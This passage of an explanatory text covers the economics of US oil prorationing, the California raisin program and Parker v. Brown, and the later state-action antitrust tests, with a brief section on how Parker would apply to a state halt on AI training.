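| Cheapest way to supply the oil | 100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Quota with small wells exempt | 60,000 | 40,000 | $160,000 |
| The same, plus needless wells in the cheap field | 60,000 | 40,000 | $175,000 |

Buyers get the same amount of oil in each case, but the exemption adds $60,000 a day to the cost of producing it. The last row adds $15,000 a day for wells that owners drill only to get a larger quota.

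Now suppose the cheap field could produce 110,000 barrels a day, and without a quota buyers would take all of it at $1 a barrel. Limiting total output to 100,000 barrels raises the price to $3, so buyers pay $200,000 a day more for the oil they still get. Of this, $75,000 covers the needless costs and $125,000 is extra profit for the owners, which is a transfer from buyers rather than a waste of resources.

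Buyers also go without 10,000 barrels a day that would have cost $1 each to produce. If those barrels were worth $2 each to buyers on average, the limit itself wastes $10,000 a day, compared with the $75,000 a day wasted in this example by the way the state divides it.

### Wells drilled to earn a quota

When the state grants quotas per well, an owner can get a larger share by drilling another well, even if it isn't needed to drain the reservoir. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes this happening in East Texas, where each well was allowed to produce 225 barrels a day in September 1931. Over the next year and a half, operators drilled an average of 110 wells a week. The commission had to keep lowering the quota per well to hold down the field's total, and by December 1932 it was 37 barrels a day.

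Texas law gave wells that needed pumping a quota of 40 barrels, slightly more than free-flowing East Texas wells were then allowed. Some owners therefore spent $3,500 a well on pumping equipment to qualify for the larger quota.

A congressional committee later reported that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas. At $26,000 each, they cost about $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the field. The American Petroleum Institute's estimate for 1937 of the cost of unnecessary wells there was lower, at just over $200 million. Both figures include the cost of some wells that owners would have drilled even without quotas, to stop their neighbours from draining their land.

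The Yates field gives clearer evidence that the allocation formula mattered. The operators' private agreement divided output by acreage. When the state took over, it based half the allocation on the number of wells, and operators immediately drilled 51 more at a cost of $750,000.

### How costs rose to meet the price

In *The Combined Effects of Prorationing, the Depletion Allowance and Import Quotas*, testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, Kahn (1970) explained why the high price of oil did not make producers unusually profitable. In a competitive market, surplus capacity lowers the price until investors stop adding wells. Texas instead held the price up by cutting the number of days wells could produce, from 366 in 1948 to 194 in 1954 and 97 in 1962, so investors kept drilling.

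Each new well left less of the market for the others, which raised the cost per barrel. For example, if a well costs $50,000 a year to own and run and produces 50,000 barrels, each barrel costs $1. If the quota cuts output to 20,000 barrels and the yearly costs stay the same, each barrel costs $2.50. Kahn argued that drilling would continue until these higher costs had used up the extra profit.

In 1953 and again in January 1957, large companies that both produced and bought oil raised the price they offered. They cited rising costs to justify the increases. The states' production cuts then helped keep the price up. Kahn accepted that costs had risen but thought high prices were one of the causes.

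Tax rules encouraged drilling too. The depletion allowance let oil producers deduct a fixed percentage of their oil income. They could also deduct many drilling costs immediately, so an investor in the top tax bracket of 91 per cent bore only nine cents of each dollar spent on a dry hole. The United States drilled 19,000 development wells in 1945 and 41,000 in 1956, but Kahn did not separate the effect of the quotas from that of the tax rules.

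Kahn was especially critical of giving deeper wells larger quotas. Deep oil would still be there later, so he saw no reason to produce it while cheaper, shallower wells stood idle. The case for exempting marginal wells is stronger, but low output does not always mean a well is about to close. Kahn cited the economist Paul Homan's observation that 20,000 Pennsylvania wells were still operating while averaging less than half a barrel a day.

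### Estimates of the total cost

The best-known estimate comes from a 1964 article by Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Libecap and Wiggins, he calculated that prorationing raised the cost of producing American oil by $4 billion a year. The United States then produced roughly 2.7 billion barrels a year, so the added cost was about $1.50 a barrel, or half the selling price.

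Kahn's testimony suggests that the gap was large, though perhaps smaller than Adelman estimated. Kahn thought that young, free-flowing wells could meet most of the country's needs at a price of $2 a barrel or less. Adelman's figure is probably best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Later research supports the view that the states protected expensive oil. Libecap (1989) found that political pressure shifted production from low-cost to high-cost producers between 1933 and 1972. According to *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001), Texas's favours to high-cost producers reduced the total profit of the producing states' cartel. A single company that owned every well would also have had good reason to limit output, but it would have shut the expensive wells first.

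Prorationing was very wasteful compared with an industry that used only the wells it needed, but it may have saved money compared with the uncontrolled drilling of 1930.

### Evidence for the benefits

Supporters credited the quotas with saving both oil and drilling costs. Industry sources in the late 1940s estimated that quota rules in Texas, Louisiana, New Mexico and Mississippi prevented 100,000 unnecessary wells a year, at $100,000 each. That would have saved $10 billion a year, more than twice Adelman's estimate of the quotas' cost. The figure of 100,000 wells is hard to believe, because even in 1956, after a long drilling boom, the whole country drilled only about 57,000 exploratory and development wells.

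The evidence on recovery is better, though some early claims were also too optimistic. In the 1920s the Federal Oil Conservation Board estimated that competitive production recovered 20 to 25 per cent of the oil in a reservoir, and that controlled production could recover 85 to 90 per cent. In 1957 the *Oil and Gas Journal* put recovery at 44 per cent even in fields that a single operator ran as a whole.

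In 1957 the economist Erich Zimmermann compared ten fields discovered before formal regulation with ten discovered after it. After 15 years, output averaged 8.6 per cent of its peak in the older group and 73.9 per cent in the regulated group. This suggests that regulated fields lasted longer, but it does not show how much more oil they yielded in total. A quota lowers the peak, which makes later output look high by comparison.

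Limits on output also reduced the need for storage. In the first five months of 1928, operators at the uncontrolled Hendrick field spent $3.8 million on additional tanks and other storage. At Yates, a larger field where the private agreement limited output, storage cost $274,000.

Libecap found that the quota system also raised and stabilised nominal prices (those not adjusted for inflation) more than earlier private efforts had. Known U.S. reserves rose by more than 36 per cent between 1938 and 1939, partly because of the Illinois boom, but the price cut that followed in August 1939 did not last. Steady prices helped producers and refiners plan, but buyers paid more on average.

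### The value of spare capacity

The idle wells were also a reserve for emergencies. When the Suez Canal closed in late 1956, American producers could replace some of the Middle Eastern oil that Europe had lost. During the 1967 crisis, the commission raised the Texas allowable to a record.

This reserve was useful only if the commission released it. Oil prices rose in January 1957, during the Suez crisis, even though Texas still had idle wells. Some measures of spare capacity were also too high, because early estimates of what the fields could produce came from short tests with the wells fully open. Pressure would have dropped if operators had kept pumping at that rate.

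A government could instead store oil for emergencies. In 1967 Adelman proposed a stockpile equal to six months' supply (Dahl, Lynch and Smith 2015, *Introduction*). Stockpiles are expensive, but they don't require thousands of surplus wells or a higher price for every barrel sold in normal years.

In a 1982 review of David Prindle's history of the commission, the Texas Observer noted that Prindle had not tried to work out whether the saved oil was worth the wasted investment. The reserve had also run out more than a year before Arab exporters imposed their oil embargo in October 1973.

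### Running each field as a single unit

Under unitization, one company runs the whole field and the owners share the proceeds. This deals with the rule of capture more directly than a quota does, because an owner gains nothing by draining a neighbour's land and the operator has no reason to drill more wells than the field needs.

The gains from unitization could be large. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports that by 1951 unitization had raised output at Oklahoma's West Cement Medrano field by 70,000 barrels a day. The operator closed wells that released too much gas and pumped gas back into the reservoir.

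Partial agreements were much less effective. At the Slaughter field in West Texas, owners formed 28 separate units instead of one. To stop oil from moving between units, they drilled 427 water-injection wells along the boundaries. These wells cost more than $150 million and were not needed to produce the oil.

These are the shares of each state's oil that came from fully unitized fields:

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
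|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1962 | 76% | 27% | 11% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

The legal rules probably explain much of the difference. Wyoming's oil land was largely federal, and the federal government encouraged companies to form units before they knew where the oil was. At that stage they could agree fairly easily to share by acreage. From 1951 Oklahoma could force the remaining owners into a unit once the owners of 63 per cent of the acreage had agreed. Texas required every owner to agree, and until 1949 its antitrust laws effectively made unitization illegal.

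Libecap and Wiggins estimated that the federal rules raised the unitized share by about 58 percentage points on average compared with Texas, and that Oklahoma's rules raised it by about 37. These estimates allow for average field size and how depleted each state's fields were. With only three states, it is difficult to rule out other differences between them as explanations, such as the number of small landowners.

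### Why small producers resisted

Many small producers did better when they could drain their neighbours' oil. In 1931, seven East Texas companies with 94 acres between them were producing 50,000 barrels a day, or about 500 barrels an acre, compared with a field average of 10. Sharing the field's revenue by acreage would have taken away most of their income.

The small producers also bore little of the damage that fast pumping did to the reservoir. In a simplified version of the model that Libecap and Wiggins use, a company keeps increasing its output until:

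**price = its own cost per barrel + its share of field output × the cost that one more barrel imposes on the whole field**

Suppose pumping one more barrel lowers the field's pressure and so adds 50 cents to the field's total costs. A company with half the field's output bears 25 cents of this, while a company with 1 per cent bears half a cent. The large company therefore has a much stronger reason to slow its pumping.

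Small producers also had more defensible reasons to object. A unit agreement fixed each owner's share permanently, and engineers often disagreed about how much oil lay under each tract. At the Prentice field in West Texas, estimates of how much space the rock had for oil differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. A large company with many tracts could lose on one and gain on another, but an owner with a single good tract could lose heavily from a bad estimate.

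Texas had about 3,400 small independent producers in 1948, many of them in East Texas, with considerable political influence. The commission routinely exempted small tracts from its rules on the distance between wells, and one acre in Kilgore had 27 producing wells. The small producers' association opposed both compulsory unitization and quotas based on acreage. The Texas Observer (1973) reported an estimate that unitization could recover another 9 billion barrels from the state's fields, but bills to make it compulsory repeatedly failed.

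Libecap and Wiggins argue that no limit would have been possible without generous quotas for small producers. This is plausible for Hendrick, where the formula gave half the weight to the number of wells, and operators complied once the state enforced it. The argument is harder to apply to East Texas, because small producers there got quotas per well and still broke them.

### Which losses came from the limit itself

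Much of the waste came from how Texas divided the quota rather than from the quota's size. The state could have kept the same limit without rewarding owners for drilling extra wells in a field, for example by allocating output by acreage or requiring unitization.

It could also have let owners sell their quotas. In the two-field example, with oil at $3, the owner of an expensive well makes a profit of 50 cents a barrel, while the owner of a cheap well could make $2. Both would gain if the cheap well's owner paid $1 a barrel for the other's quota. Production would move to the cheap field, and total output would stay the same.

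Buyers would still have paid a higher price and gone without some oil, because the limit itself caused those losses. The limit also reduced the benefit of unitization. If a newly unitized field could produce more, the state had to cut output elsewhere to keep the total the same, and regulators often restricted the increase because other producers objected.

Exploration was excessive both because the limit kept the price high and because the allocation rules gave new fields quotas or temporary exemptions without making their owners buy a share from existing producers.

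Adelman's $4 billion covers higher production costs but not the value of the oil that buyers went without. Kahn thought total demand for oil responded little to its price, so that second loss was probably much smaller.

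## The California raisin program and Parker v. Brown

In Parker v. Brown (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's limits on raisin sales, even though the state openly intended them to raise prices. Texas officials could defend their oil quotas as a way to protect underground reservoirs, but California had no such argument because one grower's harvest does not deplete another's.

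### Too many raisins

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the price of raisins peaked at $235 a ton in 1921. Growers planted many more vines, and the price fell. In most years after 1922 a ton sold for $40 to $60, but acreage kept growing until 1926. Production peaked at 290,000 tons in 1938. Typically, 30 to 50 per cent of the crop was still unsold at the end of each season.

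A University of California study estimated that the Thompson Seedless variety cost about $50 a ton to grow on a good farm and $72 on a typical one. These figures include the grower's own labour and interest on the investment, so a grower who earned less might still have covered the cash expenses. Growers had received as much as $72 a ton only once since 1922.

Eight counties in California's San Joaquin Valley produced almost all the raisins that Americans ate and nearly half the world's crop. Between 90 and 95 per cent of California's raisins went to other states or abroad, so a higher price would benefit California growers mostly at the expense of buyers elsewhere.

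Growers first tried to limit sales voluntarily. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) describes how independent farmers and shippers repeatedly undercut the cooperatives, much as companies outside the Yates agreement had weakened it. The Federal Farm Board lent more than $11 million to support raisin marketing in 1929 and 1930. From May 1934 to September 1935, a federal agreement set minimum prices and held back part of the crop.

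### The steps in the Prorate Act

The California Agricultural Prorate Act of 1933 gave growers a way to make a limit binding on everyone. Its opening section condemned the "unreasonable waste of agricultural wealth" that came from delivering more of a crop than the market needed, as quoted by the Supreme Court of California in *Agricultural Prorate Com. v. Superior Ct* (1936). This was economic waste, which Texas had refused in 1929 to accept as a ground for limiting oil production.

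By 1940 the procedure had five steps:

1. Ten producers of a crop petitioned a state commission to set up a program in a particular zone. The commission consisted of the state's Director of Agriculture and eight members whom the governor appointed and the state senate confirmed.
2. The commission held a public hearing. To grant the petition, it had to find that a program would prevent agricultural waste and conserve the state's agricultural wealth without giving producers unreasonable profits.
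3. Growers in the zone nominated candidates for a program committee. The Director chose the members from this list, with the commission's approval, and could add up to two packers or other handlers.
4. The committee drafted a program. The commission held another hearing and could approve the draft or change it.
5. The Director put the program into effect if 65 per cent of the zone's producers, owning 51 per cent of the acreage, consented.

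The program then also bound the growers who had voted against it. Selling, buying or holding the crop without authorisation was a crime, and a violator could also owe the state $500 for each offence.

In 1936 the California court upheld the Act in a dispute over lemons. About 99 per cent of the lemons sold as fresh fruit left the state.

### What happened to 100 tons of raisins

The 1940 raisin program took effect on September 7. Growers had to bring all the raisins they wanted to market to receiving stations, where the committee graded them. It set aside any that were unfit to eat and divided each grower's standard raisins three ways:

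- At least 20 per cent went into a surplus pool. The committee could sell these raisins only for by-products and other uses outside the normal trade.
- Another 50 per cent went into a stabilisation pool. The committee sold these to the normal trade as demand allowed, and never below the market price.
- The grower could sell the remaining 30 per cent, called free tonnage, after paying $2.50 a ton for a certificate.

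Growers received advances, financed by a federal agency, before the committee sold their pooled raisins, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California in *Brown v. Parker* (1941). For Thompson Seedless raisins, the advance was $27.50 a ton in the surplus pool and $55 a ton in the stabilisation pool.

Suppose a grower brought in 100 tons of standard Thompson Seedless raisins and sold the free tonnage at $55 a ton:

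| | Tons | Early payment |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus pool | 20 | $550 |
| Stabilisation pool | 50 | $2,750 |
| Free tonnage, after the certificate fee | 30 | $1,575 |
| Total | 100 | $4,875 |

The grower also kept a share of anything the pools later earned above the advances. The committee's opening price for Thompson Seedless raisins from the stabilisation pool was $60 a ton. At that price the 50 tons would bring in $3,000, or $250 more than the advance, before any deductions.

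Before the program began, growers could expect $45 a ton for the 1940 crop. Immediately after it began, the price rose to $55 or more. The limit on sales may not explain the whole increase, because the federal money also spared growers from having to sell quickly for cash.

The program delayed many sales rather than preventing them. Growers' pooled raisins served as collateral for the federal loans, and packers eventually bought 76,000 of the 109,000 tons pledged. A federal agency took the other 33,000 tons for poor relief and wartime aid to allies.

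The program also did not limit planting. A grower's free tonnage was a percentage of their own crop, so a grower who produced twice as much could sell twice as much. If the higher price lasted, it would encourage more of the planting that had caused the surplus.

### Porter Brown's lawsuit

Porter Brown grew raisins in Fresno County but was mainly a packer who bought, prepared and sold other growers' raisins. He grew 200 tons of the 1940 crop himself and expected to sell 3,000 tons at $60 a ton.

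Under the program, Brown could buy directly from growers only if they had certificates. He had to get other raisins from the committee, which could refuse to supply a packer holding uncertified raisins. He had taken out-of-state orders that he could not fill with free tonnage. The state claimed $13,000 in penalties from him, and he sued the officials running the program, including William Parker, the Director of Agriculture.

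In July 1941 the district court ruled for Brown, two to one. The majority called the program a "controlled embargo" and held that it interfered directly with interstate commerce. *Champlin* had allowed Oklahoma to limit oil production, but in the majority's view raisin production was already over when the grapes dried. The majority reasoned that if California could hold back a finished crop until officials thought the market was ready, every state could do the same with all of its crops and industries. The judges suggested using federal law to control the raisin supply instead.

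Judge Leon Yankwich dissented. He argued that raisins were not ready for the national market until a packer had cleaned and prepared them, so the program applied before interstate commerce began. He also thought the majority's reasoning went too far. Wage and safety laws raise costs and so reduce how much a state's businesses produce for sale elsewhere, but nobody thought this alone made them unconstitutional.

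With the injunction in place, Brown sold all but 12 tons of his own crop. California appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard the case twice and reversed the ruling on January 4, 1943. The next month, the California Court of Appeal applied that decision in a separate state case, *Raisin Proration Zone No. 1 v. Brown* (1943), and reversed a judgment in Brown's favour.

### Why the Sherman Act did not apply

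The district court had decided the case on the Commerce Clause alone, but the Supreme Court also considered the Sherman Act. Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone assumed that the program would have been illegal if the growers had set it up by private agreement, and that Congress could forbid states to run such programs. The remaining question was whether Congress had done so when it passed the Sherman Act in 1890.

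Stone concluded that Congress had not prohibited state programs like California's in the Sherman Act. The Act applies to "persons", including corporations, and never mentions restraints imposed by a state. Its sponsor had told Congress that it prevented only "business combinations". Stone thought that if Congress had wanted to stop a state from directing its own officials, it would have said so, since states are sovereign except where the Constitution or a valid federal law limits them.

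Brown's best argument was that the growers were in charge. They had petitioned for the program, nominated the committee and voted to approve the limits. Stone replied that the program got its force from the state legislature's command. The commission had adopted it, and the state enforced it with criminal penalties. The legislature had made the growers' vote a condition of its own regulation.

This is convincing for the growers who voted no, because only the state could force them to take part, but less so for the majority, who got much the same result they would have wanted from a private cartel. The majority could not set the terms alone, however, because the commission had to hold hearings and make findings, and it could change the committee's draft.

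Stone also warned that a state cannot give people immunity from the Sherman Act by authorising them to violate it or by declaring their conduct lawful. If California had only passed a law allowing raisin growers to agree on quotas, the growers would still have been open to antitrust claims. He added that the case did not involve a state joining a private agreement. Later courts developed these distinctions into more detailed tests for immunity.

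### Why the federal marketing statute did not displace the program

Brown also argued that federal farm law left no room for California's program. Under the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937, the Secretary of Agriculture could issue marketing orders, which are federal regulations on how a farm product is sold and sometimes on how much can be sold. The Court assumed that a federal order for raisins would replace the state program, but the Secretary had not yet issued one.

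The federal Act also let the Secretary cooperate with state programs. The Court could identify a conflict only if California raised the price of raisins above "parity", the level at which they would buy as much of what farmers needed as they had in an earlier base period. Growers received an average of $57.60 a ton for the 1940 crop, below the parity price of $80.41.

The parity test was generous to growers because the government calculated it from prices between 1919 and 1929, which included the boom. Raisins averaged $105.80 a ton over those years.

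### The original Commerce Clause reasoning

Stone gave two reasons why the program was consistent with the Commerce Clause. One, similar to Judge Yankwich's, was that growers sold to packers inside California, who processed the raisins before shipping them. The program therefore regulated local sales that came before interstate commerce, as the Oklahoma limits in *Champlin* had regulated production. Stone wrote that earlier rulings against state control of grain purchases were different because the buyers in those cases had shipped the grain out of the state without processing it.

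Under this reasoning, a great deal depends on where a packer removes the stems. The effect on a shopper in New York would be much the same if California growers sold finished raisins directly to other states. Stone called the test "mechanical" and did not rely on it alone.

His other reason was that courts should weigh state and national interests. He accepted that the program raised the price of raisins in other states and reduced shipments by an unknown amount. But it did not discriminate against interstate commerce, and California had a serious local problem in an important industry. The program also matched national policy. In the year ending June 1941, the federal government had 47 marketing programs for farm products, seven of them affecting California crops, and most had similar effects on supply and price.

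The Court's reliance on national policy narrows this holding. If Congress were trying to keep supplies high, a state could not assume that the same balance would favour it. Courts now analyse such cases differently, and *Parker* alone does not settle how they would treat a modern state limit.

### Federal officials on both sides

The federal government was more involved in the 1940 program than the usual summary of *Parker* suggests. U.S. Department of Agriculture officials helped draft it. The Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal agency that lends money against crops, supplied $5,146,000 on condition that California adopt it. Under the loan agreement, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture controlled the prices and sales policy for the raisins pledged as collateral.

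The Supreme Court treated this help as evidence that the program was consistent with federal farm policy. It expressly left open whether the federal marketing statute would have displaced a state program without such help.

Yet the federal government also told the Court, which had asked for its views, that the program was illegal. In the government's brief, Solicitor General Charles Fahy and Thurman Arnold, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, agreed that the program was compatible with federal farm law but argued that it violated both the Sherman Act and the Commerce Clause. They said that eliminating competition on such a scale was "irreconcilable with the very essence of the Sherman Act" (Meese 2015, *Antitrust Federalism and State Restraints of Interstate Commerce*). They also said that Congress had left states their normal powers over business, so they were not asking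 the Court to strike down every state law that reduced competition.

Stone relied on the Agriculture Department's support for the program to reject Brown's claims under the farm statute and the Commerce Clause. His Sherman Act reasoning did not depend on that support, so the immunity could later protect states that acted without federal support.

### Does federalism justify the result?

Federalism lets states make different choices and their voters judge the results. This works best when the people who pay for a policy can vote against it. Suppose the program added $10 a ton to the price of 1,000 tons of raisins, and packers passed on the full increase. If 950 tons went outside California, buyers elsewhere would pay $9,500 of the extra $10,000, while the growers receiving the money would all be in California.

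Meese quotes the antitrust scholar Frank Easterbrook making the same point about the actual program: more than 90 per cent of the overcharge fell on people outside the state. Herbert Hovenkamp, another antitrust scholar, thinks *Parker* correctly read Congress's intent but objects to letting a state impose a cartel's costs on people in other states. In 2003 a task force at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, complained that some courts ignored these out-of-state costs when granting immunity.

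A state can also run a cartel more effectively than private firms. As Alexander Volokh explains, private agreements often collapse because members cheat or new producers enter, while a state can use the law to prevent both. California's program punished cheating but left growers free to plant more vines.

In *The Scope of Antitrust Process*, Elhauge finds it odd to let state interests override a valid federal statute, since the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Stone would answer that California had not overridden federal law, because the Sherman Act did not cover the state's actions. The dispute therefore depends on why Congress did not mention states in the 1890 Act.

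Meese makes a strong case against Stone that the Sherman Act's silence on state cartels was not a sign of respect for state sovereignty. In 1890 courts did not let states directly restrain interstate commerce or let Congress regulate farming or manufacturing. Congress would have had no reason to address state cartels in the Act, because the Constitution already seemed to prohibit any that directly restrained interstate trade. After 1937 the Supreme Court greatly expanded federal power and relaxed the limits on states, which created a conflict that the 1890 Congress had not considered.

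But this history does not show that the Sherman Act should now cover states. A statute ordering growers to hold back raisins is not a contract or conspiracy in the ordinary sense. If every state law that reduced competition could be challenged under the Act, federal judges would be reviewing taxi rules, zoning and professional licences. Meese takes these objections seriously and would prefer to leave states outside the Act but overrule *Parker*'s Commerce Clause holding, so that courts could strike down state restraints that impose substantial costs elsewhere.

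Stone's Commerce Clause ruling seems a better target for criticism than the antitrust immunity. His reading of the Sherman Act fits its words, and Congress can change the Act if it disagrees. His Commerce Clause ruling gave much less protection to buyers in other states. In 1940 those buyers were at least represented in the federal government, which was financing the program, but a state acting alone could not offer that defense.

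### A state halt to AI training under Parker

Suppose California ordered developers to stop training models above a set number of FLOP. *Parker* would give the state a good defence against a Sherman Act claim, because the limit would come from its legislature. A law that merely allowed frontier developers to agree on a pause would have a weaker defence, because Stone warned that a state cannot give people immunity from the Act by authorising them to violate it. If the state copied the Prorate Act and let developers nominate a committee to write the limits, the defence would depend more on what state officials reviewed and decided.

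A training halt would also help and hurt different groups than the raisin program did. Customers in other states might have to wait for better models, but California's own developers would lose business too. Higher raisin prices mainly benefited California growers, whereas any reduction in danger from AI would benefit people everywhere. A halt therefore looks less like an attempt to enrich local producers at outsiders' expense, unless it mainly benefited developers already selling powerful models.

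California might not have federal support for a training halt. The Justice Department and the National Economic Council requested examples of state rules that burden business elsewhere. ICLE's *Comments on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects on the National Economy*, from a research group critical of such laws, responds to that request. If federal officials opposed the halt, California could not argue that it agreed with national policy, which helped the state in 1943. Congress could also override the halt, as Stone assumed it could have done with the raisin program.

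A halt ordered by Congress would not need *Parker*, because Congress can make exceptions to its own antitrust laws.

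## When government involvement protects firms from antitrust law

The Supreme Court upheld California's raisin limits in *Parker* because the state itself had ordered them. Three years earlier, the Court had reinstated the convictions of oil companies that shared the aims of federal officials. Those officials had given the companies some encouragement but had not ordered them to act.

### Surplus gasoline and "dancing partners"

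In early 1935, about 17 independent refiners in the Mid-Continent oil fields were making gasoline that they couldn't store and that had no regular buyers. They sold it for whatever price they could get, which pulled down the general price. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court described how the major oil companies responded. Each company chose one or more refiners as its "dancing partner" and bought their surplus at the going market price. A committee surveyed the surplus each month, usually 600 to 800 tank cars, and found buyers for it. The companies signed no contract, and nobody faced a penalty for staying out.

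The purchases had a large effect for their size. Prosecutors said that refiners sold less than 5 per cent of Midwestern gasoline on the spot market, where they sold single lots for prompt delivery. But most of the big companies' contracts with wholesalers tied the price to the spot price, so supporting the spot price raised the price of far more gasoline. Between early March and mid-June, the average price at Midwestern service stations rose from 12.56 to 13.83 cents a gallon before tax.

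The companies thought their plan was hopeless while gasoline made from hot oil kept arriving, so they waited for the Connally Act. The new federal board issued its first certificates on March 4, 1935, and the companies started buying on March 7.

### What federal officials had encouraged

Harold Ickes, who administered the petroleum code under the National Industrial Recovery Act, told an industry committee in 1933 that their task was to "stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis". He approved four earlier gasoline-buying programs, which used formal contracts and did not work. In July 1934 he asked Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, to organise committees to end local price wars.

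Arnott told Ickes's petroleum board about the new purchases in March 1935. When the board's chairman asked whether they violated the antitrust laws, Arnott said he did not think so. The board did not tell him to stop, but he had not asked for its approval. He complained to an industry meeting that earlier agreements sent to Washington had disappeared "in a sort of cloud of mystery".

On April 2 Ickes warned Arnott in writing that agreements that might conflict with antitrust law needed specific approval, and he offered to consider such agreements. The companies never obtained approval. The Recovery Act expired in June, and the companies continued their purchases into 1936.

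### Why the defence failed

The companies admitted they lacked the approval that would have made them immune. They wanted the jury to consider the officials' support as evidence that removing a harmful surplus was reasonable. The Court held that the officials' support was irrelevant, because buying up a surplus to keep prices from falling is a form of price fixing, which is illegal per se.

The Court added that the companies would have gained no immunity even if federal employees had "winked at" the purchases. Congress had provided one route to an exemption, a code that the President approved. If an official could grant an exemption informally, people without authority from Congress would be deciding national policy. Even a proper approval would have lapsed with the Recovery Act in June 1935.

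At trial the companies argued that other forces had raised the price, including state limits on crude production and the Connally Act. Those measures probably did help raise it, and they were lawful. A Texas producer who kept to a state quota was obeying a commission that acted under a statute. Arnott's committee also kept surplus supplies from lowering the price, but no statute gave it the authority to do so.

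Ickes had told the companies in writing how to make an agreement legal, and they carried on without doing so. That makes the ruling seem less harsh, even though they had kept officials informed.

### The two-part test for state policies

*Parker* protected restraints that a state imposes as sovereign, but states often leave the details to others. The U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) set the test for those cases. California made wine producers file resale prices with the state and punished wholesalers who charged less. It accused Midcal, a wholesaler, of selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed prices.

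The Court held that such a restraint is immune only if the state has clearly articulated a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how private parties carry it out. California's wine law met the first condition because its purpose was plain. It failed the second because the state enforced whatever prices the producers chose, without reviewing whether they were reasonable. The wine scheme was therefore not immune, even though state law compelled wholesalers to comply.

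A restraint that the legislature itself imposes does not have to pass this test. The difficult cases are those in which a city, a board or a group of companies makes the actual decision.

### How clear the state's policy must be

In 1975 the Court had denied immunity to a minimum fee schedule for Virginia lawyers, explaining that the state must compel a restraint, not just prompt it. It relaxed this requirement in *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985). Four southeastern states allowed trucking companies to propose rates jointly to state commissions but did not require them to do so. The Court held the truckers immune because the states clearly intended to replace competition with regulation. The federal government had conceded that the commissions supervised the rates.

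On the same day, the Court decided *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire*. Eau Claire, Wisconsin, would treat sewage from neighbouring areas only if they joined the city and used its other sewage services. Nearby towns accused it of using its monopoly over treatment to take over sewage collection. The city won because state law let it choose the area it served, and some loss of competition was a foreseeable result. The Court also excused cities from active supervision when they act for themselves, since they have little reason to fix prices for private gain.

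Courts then applied the foreseeability standard generously until the U.S. Supreme Court tightened it in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013). A public hospital authority in Albany, Georgia, had arranged to buy a rival hospital, which would give it control of 86 per cent of the local market. Georgia law let such authorities acquire hospitals. The Court unanimously denied immunity because a general power to make acquisitions, which any company has, does not imply permission to create a monopoly. The Court later restated the rule as requiring that the loss of competition be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power the legislature granted.

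### What counts as active supervision

*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) concerned a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, who had declined to become a partner in the local clinic. Doctors from the clinic took part in proceedings to end his privileges at the town's only hospital. Oregon required hospitals to review their doctors' work, but no state official had the power to overturn a decision that conflicted with state policy. The clinic's doctors were therefore not immune from the surgeon's antitrust claim.

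In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), officials had the power to intervene but seldom used it. Title insurance companies jointly set fees for searching property records and filed them with state regulators. The fees took effect unless a regulator objected within a set time. In Wisconsin and Montana, officials at most checked the arithmetic, so the Court denied the insurers antitrust immunity there. It sent the questions about two other states back to a lower court.

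The strictest ruling was the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), which concerned a state agency with eight seats, six of them for practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people without dental licences to stop whitening teeth. It also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling them, and the competitors left the market.

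State law did not mention teeth whitening. A formal rule against it would have needed approval from an independent state commission, but the board sent letters instead. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, eight of the board's ten members at the time had earned substantial fees from whitening.

By six votes to three, the Court held that a board needs active supervision if people working in the market it regulates hold a controlling number of its seats. Calling the board a state agency made no difference. Supervision does not have to be daily, but a supervisor must:

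- review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure
- have the power to veto or change it
- actually make a decision, since the possibility of review is not enough
- not work in the same market.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Court had left important terms undefined. The Court did not explain whether a "controlling number" could be less than a majority, or whether a dentist who stopped practising while serving on the board was still active in the market.

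### Later rulings in the appeals courts

Federal appeals courts have since applied these conditions quite strictly. In *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered an ordinance that let drivers for companies such as Uber bargain collectively over pay. State law allowed cities to regulate hired transport, but the court found no clear state policy of letting private parties fix these fees. It also held that city supervision could not replace state supervision. Seattle lost its immunity, although the city had adopted the ordinance.

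The same year, in *Veritext v. Bonin*, the Fifth Circuit revived an antitrust claim against members of a Louisiana board of court reporters. The board had tried to stop reporting firms from giving discounts to frequent customers such as insurers. The legislature had a clear policy on such contracts, but the state did not actively supervise the board's enforcement.

In a 2021 case between SmileDirectClub and members of Georgia's dental board, the Eleventh Circuit ruled that officials could not immediately appeal a court's decision to deny them immunity. Even officials who would eventually win may therefore have to go through a trial.

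### Would the raisin program pass today?

Alito thought *Parker* would have been decided differently under the majority's approach, because California's program depended on growers' participation and approval. He was probably too pessimistic about the program as a whole. The Prorate Act clearly authorised limits on sales, so it would meet the first condition. A state commission also held hearings on the growers' draft and could change it, which looks like real review of its substance. In *Midcal*, the Court had already attributed the result in *Parker* to this "extensive official oversight".

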